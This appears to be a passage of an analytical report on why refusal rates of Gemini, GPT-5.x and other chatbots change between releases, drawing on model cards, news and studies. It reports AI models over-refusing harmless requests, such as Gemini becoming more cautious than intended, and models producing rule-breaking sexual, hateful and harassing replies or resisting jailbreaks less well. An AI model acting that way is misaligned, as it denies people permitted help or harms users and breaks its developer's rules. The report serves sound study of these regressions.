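Several of these causes overlap. Reasoning training is also a form of harmless further training, and a tester who sees fewer refusals and better mathematics can't tell whether the reasoning or something else in the new data was responsible. Safety data and surface cues both make a model refuse harmless requests near forbidden subjects. Testers can help separate these two causes with pairs of prompts, such as a request about "shooting" a photo and the same request with "taking". If the model refuses only the first, it is reacting to the word "shooting".

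The rise in refusals in Claude Opus 4.7 fits the top two rows best, since most of the requests that went from answered to refused were harmless but close to dangerous ones. Reasoning training and a reward for user approval would more likely have reduced refusals. However, a deliberate block on biology would also produce this pattern.

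## Unintended changes that developers have documented

Developers sometimes admit that they didn't intend a change in refusals. Google and OpenAI have both done so since 2024, mostly in the model cards (Google) and system cards (OpenAI) they publish for new models. Developers can see the training data and the test replies, so their accounts can settle questions that outsiders can't. But they choose what to test and how to describe the results.

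### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot found that its new image generator made historically inaccurate pictures, which showed people of various ethnicities and often left out white people. The pictures went viral, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* reports that Google disabled the tool on February 22, about three weeks after its launch.

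The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range makes no sense. He wrote that the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" over time and refused some harmless prompts entirely.

Raghavan doesn't say that the tuning for diversity made the bot cautious, although Android Central reports that it did. Google had also tuned the generator to avoid violent images, sexual images and depictions of real people, which seems a likelier source of excess caution, but he doesn't make that connection either. The words "over time" are also puzzling, because a model's weights don't change after launch unless the company replaces them. If the caution grew during those three weeks, Google must have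 changed the weights or another part of the system. Raghavan doesn't say what changed, and he gives no refusal rates.

According to Google, the refusals were a side effect. If the tuning against violent and sexual images caused them, "mixed" would be a better label, because Google would have chosen more caution but got more than it intended.

The remedy raised refusals further, since Gemini now declined every request for a picture of a person. This was a policy decision, and it lasted much longer than the accident. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the feature's return to August 28, just over six months after Google switched it off. At first, it was available only as an early-access version in English for paying and business users. Free users still didn't have it on October 9, according to 9to5Google (2024). Li's *Imagen 3 people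 generation starts appearing for free Gemini users* reports that it reached some of them in early 2025, so they had waited about a year.

In its August announcement, *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better test sets, exercises in which people try to break the system, and clear product principles. Google still didn't allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of minors. A tester who compared Gemini in March and September 2024 would have found a large drop in refusals for paying users, mostly because Google had lifted its own block.

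### Gemini 2.5 Flash

In Google's automated tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and relatively cheap model, broke the company's content rules more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports the results. The table gives the change from Gemini 2.0 Flash in percentage points.

| Test | April preview | Final release |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, text prompts | +4.1 | +8.7 |
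| Rule violations, several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Rule violations, image prompts | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

Google published only the changes in percentage, so an increase of 8.7 points could mean a rise from 1% to 9.7% or from 30% to 38.7%.

Google plays down the decline in the card. Its staff reviewed the flagged replies and found that nearly all were either false positives or "not egregious". The genuine violations were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly for creative purposes such as historical fiction. The rules listed in the card forbid sexually *explicit* content, so some of the suggestive replies may not have broken them. Evaluators outside the development team, using prompts the team hadn't seen, found the model about as safe as Gemini 2.0 Flash on content rules. This is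 somewhat reassuring, but Google didn't publish the evaluators' figures or say what share of the flagged replies were false positives.

Google also wrote that it focused on following instructions and that its new models were more willing to engage with prompts that older ones may have wrongly refused. It doesn't directly blame this for the violations, but the connection is plausible. A model that follows instructions more closely would be expected to fail mainly on explicit requests, which is where Google found the failures. Both instruction-following and violations also rose again between the preview and the final release. "Mixed" is therefore the best label, since Google wanted fewer refusals but nothing in the card suggests that it wanted more hateful content.

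The decline grew in the roughly two months after the April preview, but Google still released the final version. In the card's section on known safety limitations, the company named tone as the main problem, because the model could still sound "preachy".

### Later Gemini cards

Google's later cards add a test for unjustified refusals on borderline prompts. Google marks increases on this test as "non-egregious", as it does increases in violations, so a plus sign presumably means more unjustified refusals. The differences are again in percentage points.

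| Model | Compared with | Violations, text | Violations, image prompts | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +3.1 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 Pro | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 | −21.7 | −14.41 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3 Flash | −3.9 | 0 | +0.8 |

Adding up the Flash rows can't show whether Google repaired the 2025 decline. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) warns that its figures can't be compared with those in earlier cards because Google has changed its tests. The sum would put text violations 1.7 points above Gemini 2.0 Flash and violations on image prompts 10.6 points above it. The text score improved in both later Flash models, but nobody outside Google can tell whether either is back to the level of Gemini 2.0 Flash, because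 neither card includes that comparison.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) reports a regression in the other direction, an increase in wrong refusals. Text violations fell by 10.4 points in the same release, so the extra refusals may have been a side effect of making the model safer. Google doesn't give a cause and says in its summary only that unjustified refusals remained low. The increase is still unexplained, as is the much smaller one in the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026).

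Wrong refusals and violations don't always trade off, though. Both fell in Gemini 3 Flash and in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite*. In the threshold model, moving the threshold can't lower both, so both Gemini models must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, at least on Google's prompts.

A new release can also leave refusals almost unchanged. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) shows no change larger than 0.33 points on the tests in the table. This may be because Google built the model on Gemini 3 Pro, although Gemini 3.5 Flash, also built on its predecessor, changed more.

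### GPT-5 and GPT-5.1

OpenAI publishes test scores, which makes its regressions easier to examine. Its main test, Production Benchmarks, uses difficult conversations modelled on real use. The metric is called not_unsafe, and a lower score means more forbidden replies, though the test doesn't directly count refusals.

The October 2025 update on distress raised GPT-5 Instant's mental health score from 0.273 to 0.926, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Scores also rose for sexual or exploitative content, from 0.785 to 0.910, and for non-violent illicit requests, from 0.720 to 0.800. OpenAI had announced only the work on distress. The other gains may be a side effect of that work, or OpenAI may have worked on those subjects without mentioning it. OpenAI didn't report over-refusal, so the model may also have become more cautious with harmless requests.

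GPT-5.1 followed on November 12. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the Thinking model regressed slightly on harassment, hateful language and forbidden sexual content. Its harassment score fell from 0.815 to 0.747. OpenAI said it was working on improvements, which is good evidence that the decline was an unintended side effect.

Whether GPT-5.1 Instant got worse at handling sexual content depends on which earlier version it is compared with. OpenAI scored the August version of GPT-5 Instant at 0.782, the October version at 0.951 and GPT-5.1 Instant at 0.917. A tester who missed the October update would report an improvement of 0.135 instead of a decline of 0.034.

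The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.1 API with improved coding capabilities and new developer features* connects the declines to the new model's warmer, more empathetic replies. This might explain why the Instant model's score for emotional reliance fell from 0.986 to 0.945, but it explains the harassment results poorly. The Instant model's harassment score rose from 0.745 to 0.836 while the Thinking model's fell, even though OpenAI described the Instant model as the more conversational one.

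GPT-5.2 Thinking, released 29 days after GPT-5.1, scored 0.859 on harassment, higher than both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5. But GPT-5.1 Thinking's earlier regression on sexual content may not have been real. The GPT-5.2 card lists its score as 0.927 instead of the original 0.895, which puts it above the 0.906 that GPT-5 scored in November. Its score for personal data fell from 1.000 to 0.931 between the two cards. OpenAI notes that results vary and that it uses the latest version of each older model, so either the test or the model could have changed. The harassment score barely moved, from 0.747 to 0.749, which makes that decline much more credible.

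### GPT-5.2 Instant

While the Thinking model recovered in December 2025, the Instant model got worse on several of the same subjects.

| Test | Instant, 5.1 | Instant, 5.2 | Thinking, 5.1 | Thinking, 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit requests | 0.853 | 0.827 | 0.856 | 0.953 |
| Harassment | 0.836 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 0.859 |
| Hate | 0.897 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.923 |
| Mental health | 0.883 | 0.995 | 0.684 | 0.915 |
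| Jailbreaks | 0.976 | 0.878 | 0.959 | 0.975 |

A looser policy is an unlikely cause. OpenAI's graders check replies against its policy, so if the company had decided to allow more, replies that used to count as forbidden would pass, and the scores would rise. A falling score means the model now produces more of what the rules forbid. The Thinking model improved on every test in the table, so the problem was probably specific to how OpenAI trained the Instant model.

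The error rate on the jailbreak test rose from 2.4% for GPT-5.1 Instant to 12.2% for GPT-5.2 Instant. The rise would have been much smaller on the full set of prompts, because OpenAI had removed those that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, handled safely every time. The October version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.957 to 0.981 on an earlier, unfiltered form of the test and only 0.850 on the filtered one. The decline was still large, since GPT-5.2 Instant lost more than three quarters of what GPT-5.1 Instant had gained over the October version.

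OpenAI attributed part of the drop to grader errors and the rest to a regression on illicit requests. That regression is a side effect, because OpenAI treated it as a fault and the replies break its rules. The drops on hate and harassment fit the same description, although OpenAI didn't discuss them individually. The change in sexual text that OpenAI found in the same model has to be considered separately, because the company had also planned to loosen its rule on such text.

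OpenAI promises in the card to investigate the illicit regression for future updates. In April 2026 it added a long section to the web version about monitoring the model's reasoning, but it left the promise unchanged and reported no result.

### Regressions in 2026

In the March 2026 system card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI reported that the model scored below GPT-5.2 Instant but above GPT-5.1 Instant on average. It did worse than both on forbidden sexual content, and that regression remains unexplained.

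If GPT-5.3 Instant's average score falls between those of the two older models, GPT-5.2 Instant must score higher than GPT-5.1 Instant. But in the December card, a simple average over the eleven categories is 0.916 for GPT-5.2 Instant and 0.922 for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI may weight the categories differently, or it may have changed the tests or the models in between. Outsiders trying to follow one kind of refusal over the three releases can't tell which of these explains the difference.

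Small declines have continued in OpenAI's larger models. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, Mowshowitz notes that the model resists jailbreaks slightly less well than GPT-5.4 Thinking. He thinks people who care enough will still get past the safeguards. A slight decline on one test could easily be noise, so it hardly counts as a swing in refusals.

### What the companies' own tests leave out

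Users discovered the faults in Gemini's images, and Google withdrew the feature within weeks of launch. Google and OpenAI found the declines in Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 Instant themselves, and released both models anyway. Releasing them may have been reasonable, since a few more violations on difficult prompts do less damage than a feature that fails in public. But it means a developer can know about a regression, call it minor and leave users with it until a later model.

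The OpenAI and Google cards also don't give readers enough data to calculate Youden's J. OpenAI gives scores for forbidden replies but none for over-refusal, so a model that became far too cautious would look like a success. Google reports changes in both kinds of error, but not the rates themselves.

OpenAI's choice of prompts can also hide declines. It built Production Benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so chance alone tends to make a new model look better, as it does when testers retry only the requests that an old model refused. A drop like the one in GPT-5.2 Instant's hate score is therefore more convincing than a gain of the same size. The October 2025 jump in the mental health score probably overstates the improvement too, because OpenAI created that test while working on the problem and ran it on the August model retrospectively.

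Outsiders cannot check any of this by rerunning the tests. The programmer Simon Willison called the GPT-5.1 card "somewhat frustrating" for relying on an internal benchmark. Google also uses nearly the same words in its cards for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Pro, 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash to report that losses were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. That may be true each time, but Google used it for an increase of 8.7 points in one card and 0.1 points in another, so it explains little about any particular regression. The extra detail about historical fiction in the 2.5 Flash card is more useful.

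Developers can also publish documents too late to show what they intended at release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available as a preview in March 2025 and published a simplified six-page model card three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). It had promised at an international summit to report its models' capabilities and risk assessments publicly. During those three weeks, users who noticed a change in refusals had no card to check it against, and Google could have written any explanation in the later card after seeing their complaints.

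## Sexual content in ChatGPT: a planned loosening withheld and an unplanned one released

OpenAI shelved a plan to let adults get erotica from ChatGPT. The drop in GPT-5.2 Instant's refusals of sexualized text was apparently a training accident. Because both cases involve the same product and the same kind of content, they allow a closer comparison between a policy decision and a training accident than cases from different companies do.

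### The promise of erotica for verified adults

Under the February 2025 Model Spec, ChatGPT could write erotica only in appropriate contexts. On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on X that the company would roll out age-gating more fully in December and allow erotica for verified adults, as heise online's *Adult Mode* and The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* (2025) report. According to Fortune (2025), Altman presented this as a way to "treat adult users like adults". At the time, critics were scrutinising ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health, and xAI already offered sexually explicit chatbot companions. On October 15, Altman posted that he had meant erotica as "just one example" of more freedom for adults.

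The promise is unusually specific for a statement about refusals, since it includes the type of content, the direction of the change, the users affected and the month. A tester could have used it to predict that refusals of erotica would fall in December for verified adults and stay the same for everyone else.

OpenAI's October 3 update had made ChatGPT stricter by making GPT-5 Instant less likely to write forbidden sexual content. Someone who read Altman's post and asked ChatGPT for sexual content that evening was probably more likely to be refused than in August.

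### Telling adults from minors

To offer erotica only to adults, OpenAI had to know which users were adults. It turned to age prediction, which it was starting to introduce when it released GPT-5.2. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, dates the rollout on ChatGPT's consumer plans to January 20, 2026, with the EU to follow within weeks. According to Sherwood News, an adult whom the system wrongly flags as under 18 has to send a selfie to an identity verification service. Sherwood News also linked the system to OpenAI's plan to allow erotica "in the near future".

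The system also made the opposite error, at one point classifying minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. The article reports 100 million underage users a week. If the error rate held for all of them, ChatGPT would treat about 12 million minors as adults.

The harm from mistaking a minor for an adult depends on what ChatGPT allows adults to see. While ChatGPT refuses erotica to all users, a misclassified minor loses some extra protections but still shouldn't get erotica. Under adult mode, the same mistake could give the minor access to it. OpenAI could require stronger evidence before treating someone as an adult, but then more adults would have to send selfies. The 12% error rate would matter less if adult mode also required an identity check, which Altman's word "verified" suggests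 it would.

Age prediction still had problems in autumn 2026. In August, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version without romantic language or implied feelings, and began enrolling every user it detected as under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). If this version refuses more romantic roleplay, that change is deliberate, because OpenAI had already written such limits into its rules for teenagers.

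The nonprofit Common Sense Media then tested the detection. Over a week, its researchers sent 982 prompts from accounts they had registered as adults. The prompts suggested a teenage user, for example by mentioning middle school, and some gave an age of 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the ages in its replies but didn't switch the accounts to the teen version, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*.

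The test may be harder for OpenAI's system than real use, because the system also considers the account's age and patterns of use, and a tester's account might be new and little used. But a system that doesn't act within a week after a user says they are 13 would be a weak safeguard against minors getting erotica.

### How OpenAI stopped the plan

OpenAI did not release adult mode in December. When it released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, a spokesperson told the technology site VentureBeat that the model didn't support adult content and that the company had no timeline for it. The spokesperson said OpenAI was still working out "how to maximize user freedom while maintaining our high safety bar".

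Later that month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely. By then the company had delayed it twice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the feature, and one member warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder. Employees and investors also objected.

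TechSpot (2026) describes the commercial background to the investors' worries. Users of xAI's Grok had flooded X with digitally undressed images of people, including minors, and xAI faced bans and legal threats. OpenAI was already defending lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in suicides, and was shifting its focus from what it called "side quests" to business products. According to Android Authority, OpenAI's own explanation was that it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision.

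How much each of these reasons counted is unclear. Most were objections to the idea of adult mode, though, and people could raise them before launch because Altman had announced it five months earlier. A Crítica reports that in September 2026 ChatGPT's existing restrictions still applied to users who asked for erotica, so adult mode gets none of the four labels.

### The 2025 bug with minors' accounts

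In spring 2025, well before Altman's promise, the news site TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT wrote explicit sexual material for accounts registered to minors, including an account for a fictional 13-year-old. OpenAI replied that the Model Spec restricts erotica to narrow contexts such as scientific, historical or news reporting. A spokesperson said "a bug allowed responses outside those guidelines" and that the company was deploying a fix, according to the South African site htxt.co.za.

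Calling the behavior a "bug" is convenient for the company, but the written rule supports the label, since its exception for news reporting doesn't cover explicit roleplay with a 13-year-old. The case therefore meets both parts of the test for a side effect.

The label is still uncertain because "bug" could refer to the model's training, a faulty filter or a product setting that ignored the user's age. A fault in the age settings alone seems unlikely to explain everything, since the rule the spokesperson cited also applies to adults. The report also doesn't include a comparison with an earlier model, so it shows that ChatGPT refused too little but not that it refused less than before.

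The change could also be labelled "mixed", because OpenAI had loosened its written rules on sensitive content only in February. It may also have begun training its models to be less strict about sex, and that training may have gone further than the rules allowed. This is speculation that OpenAI's statement doesn't support, so "side effect" is the better label, though the cause may not have been training at all.

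### What changed in GPT-5.2 Instant

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Instant on December 11, 2025. Altman had promised erotica for that month. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the model "generally refuses fewer requests for mature content, specifically sexualized text output". The company didn't publish the size of the change or any of the prompts.

OpenAI found that the unplanned loosening had no material impact on users it knew to be minors, because the extra protections on their accounts appeared to be working. For everyone else, it added safeguards in ChatGPT outside the model, which its tests suggested "help to mitigate the issue".

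The benchmark table does not show the change. GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.927 for sexual content, slightly better than GPT-5.1 Instant's 0.917. The benchmark, which OpenAI built from earlier models' failures, may include few of the requests that the new model refuses less often. Alternatively, the rules may have allowed the additional text, so the grader passed it. But in that case the model would have stopped over-refusing, and OpenAI would have had little reason to call this an issue and filter the results.

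OpenAI also wrote that its testing suggested no effect on content involving minors, but the score for that category fell from 0.957 to 0.935, meaning failures rose from 4.3% to 6.5%. OpenAI rescored both models for a card published in May 2026, and the newer one was again slightly worse, at 0.908 against 0.924. Differences this small may well be noise, but the scores don't support OpenAI's statement.

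### The Instant models that followed

Sexual content became a recurring problem for the Instant models, which most ChatGPT users get. OpenAI published two later sets of scores, each covering several versions. The first is in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, and the second is in *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model's card. Higher scores mean fewer forbidden replies.

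| Model | Sexual content, May card | Sexual content, August card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.932 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.940 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.857 | 0.888 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | 0.989 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 0.970 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August version | – | 0.914 |

The two columns don't form a single series, because OpenAI's policies, graders and test sets change over time. GPT-5.5 Instant's figure rose three points between the cards even though the release was the same. Within the May column, however, the failure rate rose from 6.0% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 14.3% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 19.4% for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI marks the last increase as statistically significant on a paired McNemar test.

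The Thinking models didn't loosen along with the Instant models. In its card for GPT-5.5, the larger reasoning model, OpenAI lists sexual-content scores between 0.925 and 0.940 for all four models it compares. Whatever loosened the Instant models seems to have been specific to their training.

As it had with GPT-5.2 Instant, OpenAI wrote in the March card for GPT-5.3 Instant that it used system-level safeguards in ChatGPT "to mitigate this behavior", and it repeated almost word for word its earlier promise to keep improving them. Because the spokesperson said GPT-5.3 Instant didn't support adult content, that model's regression shouldn't be called deliberate, but its cause remains unexplained.

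The additional sexual replies from GPT-5.5 Instant fit the description of a training side effect, because they broke OpenAI's rules and the company had already shelved the plan that might have allowed them.

### Side effect or mixed?

The GPT-5.2 change is the hardest of these events to classify, because OpenAI never said it was unintended. It updated the web version of the card in April 2026 without giving a cause.

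OpenAI's wording suggests that the change was a side effect of training. The company wrote that it had "observed" the change through testing, which is an odd way to describe something it had trained the model to do. It called the result an issue and tried to mitigate it. It also wrote that the change didn't affect "other types of disallowed sexual content", and the word "other" implies that the sexualized text was disallowed too. If so, the model was breaking a rule still in force, which is enough to meet the test for a side effect.

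The December change also didn't match Altman's promise of erotica for verified adults once age-gating was in place. Age prediction was still in the early stages of its rollout, and the model became more permissive for users whose age OpenAI hadn't established, though nobody had announced a decision to do that.

The case for "mixed" starts from how a company would build adult mode. It would need a model willing to write erotica and a separate layer that blocks the text for everyone except verified adults. OpenAI's December release looks a lot like that, except that verified adults are blocked too. The company may have started training its Instant models for adult mode in the autumn, then had to filter their output because the age checks weren't ready. In that case, it would have chosen the direction of the change but not meant it to reach every user.

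There is some evidence that OpenAI did train models for this purpose. Android Authority reported that the company struggled to retrain models it had taught to avoid sexual content, which implies that it tried. But the report doesn't connect those attempts with GPT-5.2 Instant. It also says OpenAI found it hard to make its models write erotica, while the change in GPT-5.2 Instant seems to have come as a surprise.

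The later scores are consistent with both accounts. GPT-5.5 Instant got worse on sexual content in May, after OpenAI had shelved adult mode, which suggests that the plan wasn't the cause. However, OpenAI may have prepared some of that model's training data before March. The sharp recovery in the May update could have come from removing material meant for adult mode, or from fixing an accidental change that had become too large to leave to a filter.

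The right label depends on whether the training of GPT-5.2 Instant included examples or rewards intended for adult mode. If it did, the change had mixed causes. Without evidence that it did, "side effect" is the better label, because the conflict with OpenAI's rules is fairly clear from the card, while the link to Altman's plan is a guess based on timing, and an accident could have had the same effect as the plan. The label should change if OpenAI publishes training details that show the model was trained for adult mode.

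### Stopping a decision and filtering a side effect

OpenAI could stop adult mode by not launching it, so users lost nothing they already had. Advisers, employees and investors knew about the plan and had months to argue against it.

Nobody outside OpenAI could object to the GPT-5.2 change in the same way, because they didn't know about it until the model came out. When OpenAI's testers found that the model wrote sexualized text too readily, the behaviour was already in its weights. The company could have delayed the release or retrained the model, but it chose to block the text outside the model. For the next three months, it filtered this text out of the model's replies while still planning to offer erotica to adults.

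The filter's effect is hard to judge from outside because OpenAI published no figures for how much text it stops or how often it blocks a love scene that the rules allow. The safeguards OpenAI describes are in ChatGPT. VentureBeat notes that GPT-5.3 Instant was also available through the API, and OpenAI's card doesn't mention a similar safeguard there. Developers using the API may have got the looser model without the filter.

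A filter also doesn't change the model itself. OpenAI runs its benchmark without these safeguards, so the falling scores for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant reflect the models' unfiltered output. ChatGPT users may have noticed little difference if the filter worked well.

The May update to GPT-5.5 Instant is the first clear sign of a repair in the model itself. In OpenAI's August figures, failures on sexual content fell from 16.4% to 1.1%. The score for sexual content involving minors rose from 0.829 to 0.991, and the score for gore rose from 0.604 to 0.797. No other category on that benchmark gained as much as five points. OpenAI had reported significant declines on sexual content and gore when it released the model, and on no other subjects, so the improvement looks like a deliberate correction. The August card doesn't give a reason for it, however, so strictly it should be classed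 as unexplained. OpenAI also published no over-refusal figure, so the updated model may have become safer partly by refusing fiction that the rules allow.

The repair lasted only in part. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.914 on sexual content, compared with 0.970 for the June version, a difference OpenAI considered statistically significant. A smaller model released the same day, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 0.974. OpenAI's rules still prohibited the text that Sol produced more often, so this decline is another side effect of training. The company kept its filter against graphic erotic content.

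## Which cause accounts for more of the swings

Nobody has sent the same prompts to every release for years and found out why each change happened, so the two causes can't be properly compared. A few studies follow models over two or more releases, but they measure changes much better than they explain them.

### GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They asked each snapshot 100 sensitive questions that a chatbot should not answer directly, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of the questions in March and five in June, while GPT-3.5 went from two to eight.

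These totals are enough to show that GPT-4 changed. They allow at most 21 questions to have flipped to refusal and five to have flipped back, and even in that case McNemar's test gives 9.8, well above the threshold of 3.84. For GPT-3.5, the same worst case gives 3.6, so its rise could be due to chance.

The bigger change came on low-risk questions. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls in March and 22.1% in June. Its June response to a question about America's future importance in the world was that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

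Chen and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer. Their tests support this, because a popular jailbreak got GPT-4 to answer 78% of the sensitive questions in March but only 31% in June. But they also found GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. When told not to apologise or mention being an AI model, it complied on 74% of the sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. A model that doesn't follow an instruction to pick an option will decline more poll questions, whether or not OpenAI intended it. OpenAI didn't publish its first Model Spec until May 2024, so there is no public rule to check either explanation against.

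In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) measured refusals by later versions of GPT-4 in logs of real conversations. On the riskiest tenth of prompts, as scored by OpenAI's moderation tool, the March 2023 version refused 11%, the November 2023 version 42% and the January 2024 version 26%. The rise fits what Chen and colleagues found. The fall is less certain, because each version received different prompts. The November version's overall refusal rate climbed from 8.4% to 25.4% in four months, apparently because users' requests changed. That 17-point rise occurred without any change to the model, which makes the 16-point drop between the November and January versions hard to interpret.

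Kireyev mainly studied how refusals affect users. For about half of the models that the study could measure precisely, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. A company that noticed this might decide to make its models refuse less. But if it rewarded its models for keeping users talking, refusals could fall without that decision.

### Newer models on identical prompts

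Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, avoided the problem of changing prompts by sending the same 726 adversarial prompts, half of them with images, to two generations of models from four companies. People then rated how harmful each reply was and marked the outright refusals.

GPT-5 refused far less often than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 far less often than Claude Sonnet 3.5. Both newer models also gave more harmful replies. Mistral's Pixtral Large refused slightly less than the smaller Pixtral 12B, while Alibaba's Qwen Omni refused more than Qwen VL Plus. Only the directions of these differences are safe to use, because the paper's figures for their sizes are inconsistent. For text-only attacks on GPT-4o, for example, the main text gives a success rate of 4% and the appendix gives 30%.

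Ford and colleagues say they can't attribute the changes to a cause because they couldn't see the training or the filters. For GPT-5, OpenAI had announced a move away from flat refusals, which probably explains part of the fall.

An announcement can also make a change look better explained than it is. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Between July and September 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. They took the lower rate as confirmation of what OpenAI had said about GPT-5.

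However, the 2.7-point fall is poor evidence that OpenAI's policy worked. The length of the text was cited in 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals, compared with 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%, so the fall almost disappears. Length may sometimes not have been the real reason. GPT-4.1 described a page on the persecution of Uyghurs as both very long and sensitive, yet it repeated longer texts more than 380 times. Dai and colleagues also had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases for GPT-5, and they didn't count replies that summarised or shortened the page without openly refusing.

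They also found increases that OpenAI hadn't announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's didn't rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for the abortion pages rose from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's soon reached 30%. These percentages represent very few pages, just two in the case of GPT-5's 20%.

To check the abortion result, Dai and colleagues repeated some of the requests 100 times each with GPT-4.1. It openly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and never refused an unrelated page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had never refused that page in the regular rounds. If its refusal rate had always been that high, it would hardly have repeated the page in every regular round, so the increase is probably real. Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion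 medication the same week, and Dai and colleagues raise the possibility of a political motive, but they have no evidence that OpenAI made a decision.

A falling refusal rate can also hide worse answers. In February 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek refused to repeat the Wikipedia page on Taiwan. In April, it replied with its own text, which called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". Measured only by refusals, this change would look like the model becoming more open.

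### Contested speech

SpeechMap, an open project that tests whether models will write contentious speech, covers many more companies. In April 2025 the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that, on SpeechMap's prompts, OpenAI's models had become less willing to answer political requests over time. GPT-4.1 reversed the trend slightly but was still stricter than one of the company's 2024 models. In a later SpeechMap ranking of 19 companies, OpenAI came 16th and Anthropic 18th.

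This is hard to explain if written decisions drive refusals, because OpenAI had publicly embraced intellectual freedom in February 2025. One explanation is that the new Model Spec encouraged thoughtful answers to sensitive questions, whereas SpeechMap tests whether the model will write the contentious speech itself. Results depend heavily on the test. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, ranked GPT-5 second among eight models for openness on contested issues and found that refusals of controversial requests had declined since 2024.

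xAI's results are odder. Its models usually score above 90% on SpeechMap, but Grok 4 Fast scored only 78%, and someone at xAI asked for a retest. Grok 4.20 then scored 98.2% when it reasoned before answering and 62.6% when it didn't, according to a later SpeechMap post. If xAI has one content policy for both modes, a policy decision can't explain a gap of nearly 36 points within a single release. The direction fits the experiments in which reasoning training made models refuse less. SpeechMap also changed its judge model at about this time, so its older and newer scores may not form one series.

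### OpenAI's own estimate

On a related question, OpenAI wrote in February 2025 that policy updates may explain some of its models' better adherence to the Model Spec, but that "most of it stems from enhanced alignment".

The company presented this as a belief, and the claim covers the whole Spec, not just refusals, so a model could follow the Spec far better and still refuse as often as before.

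OpenAI could test the claim by scoring the old model against both versions of the rules. Suppose the old model scores 75% against the old rules and 70% against the new ones, and the new model scores 90% against the new rules. Under the new rules, the gap between the models is 20 points. Five of those points come from the change in the rules and the other 15 from better training.

A company may also eliminate wrong refusals by deliberately training its model to follow existing rules more closely. This requires no new rule and isn't a training side effect. The four labels don't fit such a change well, because it counts as "unexplained" unless the developer says which content it worked on.

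### Twenty-eight changes

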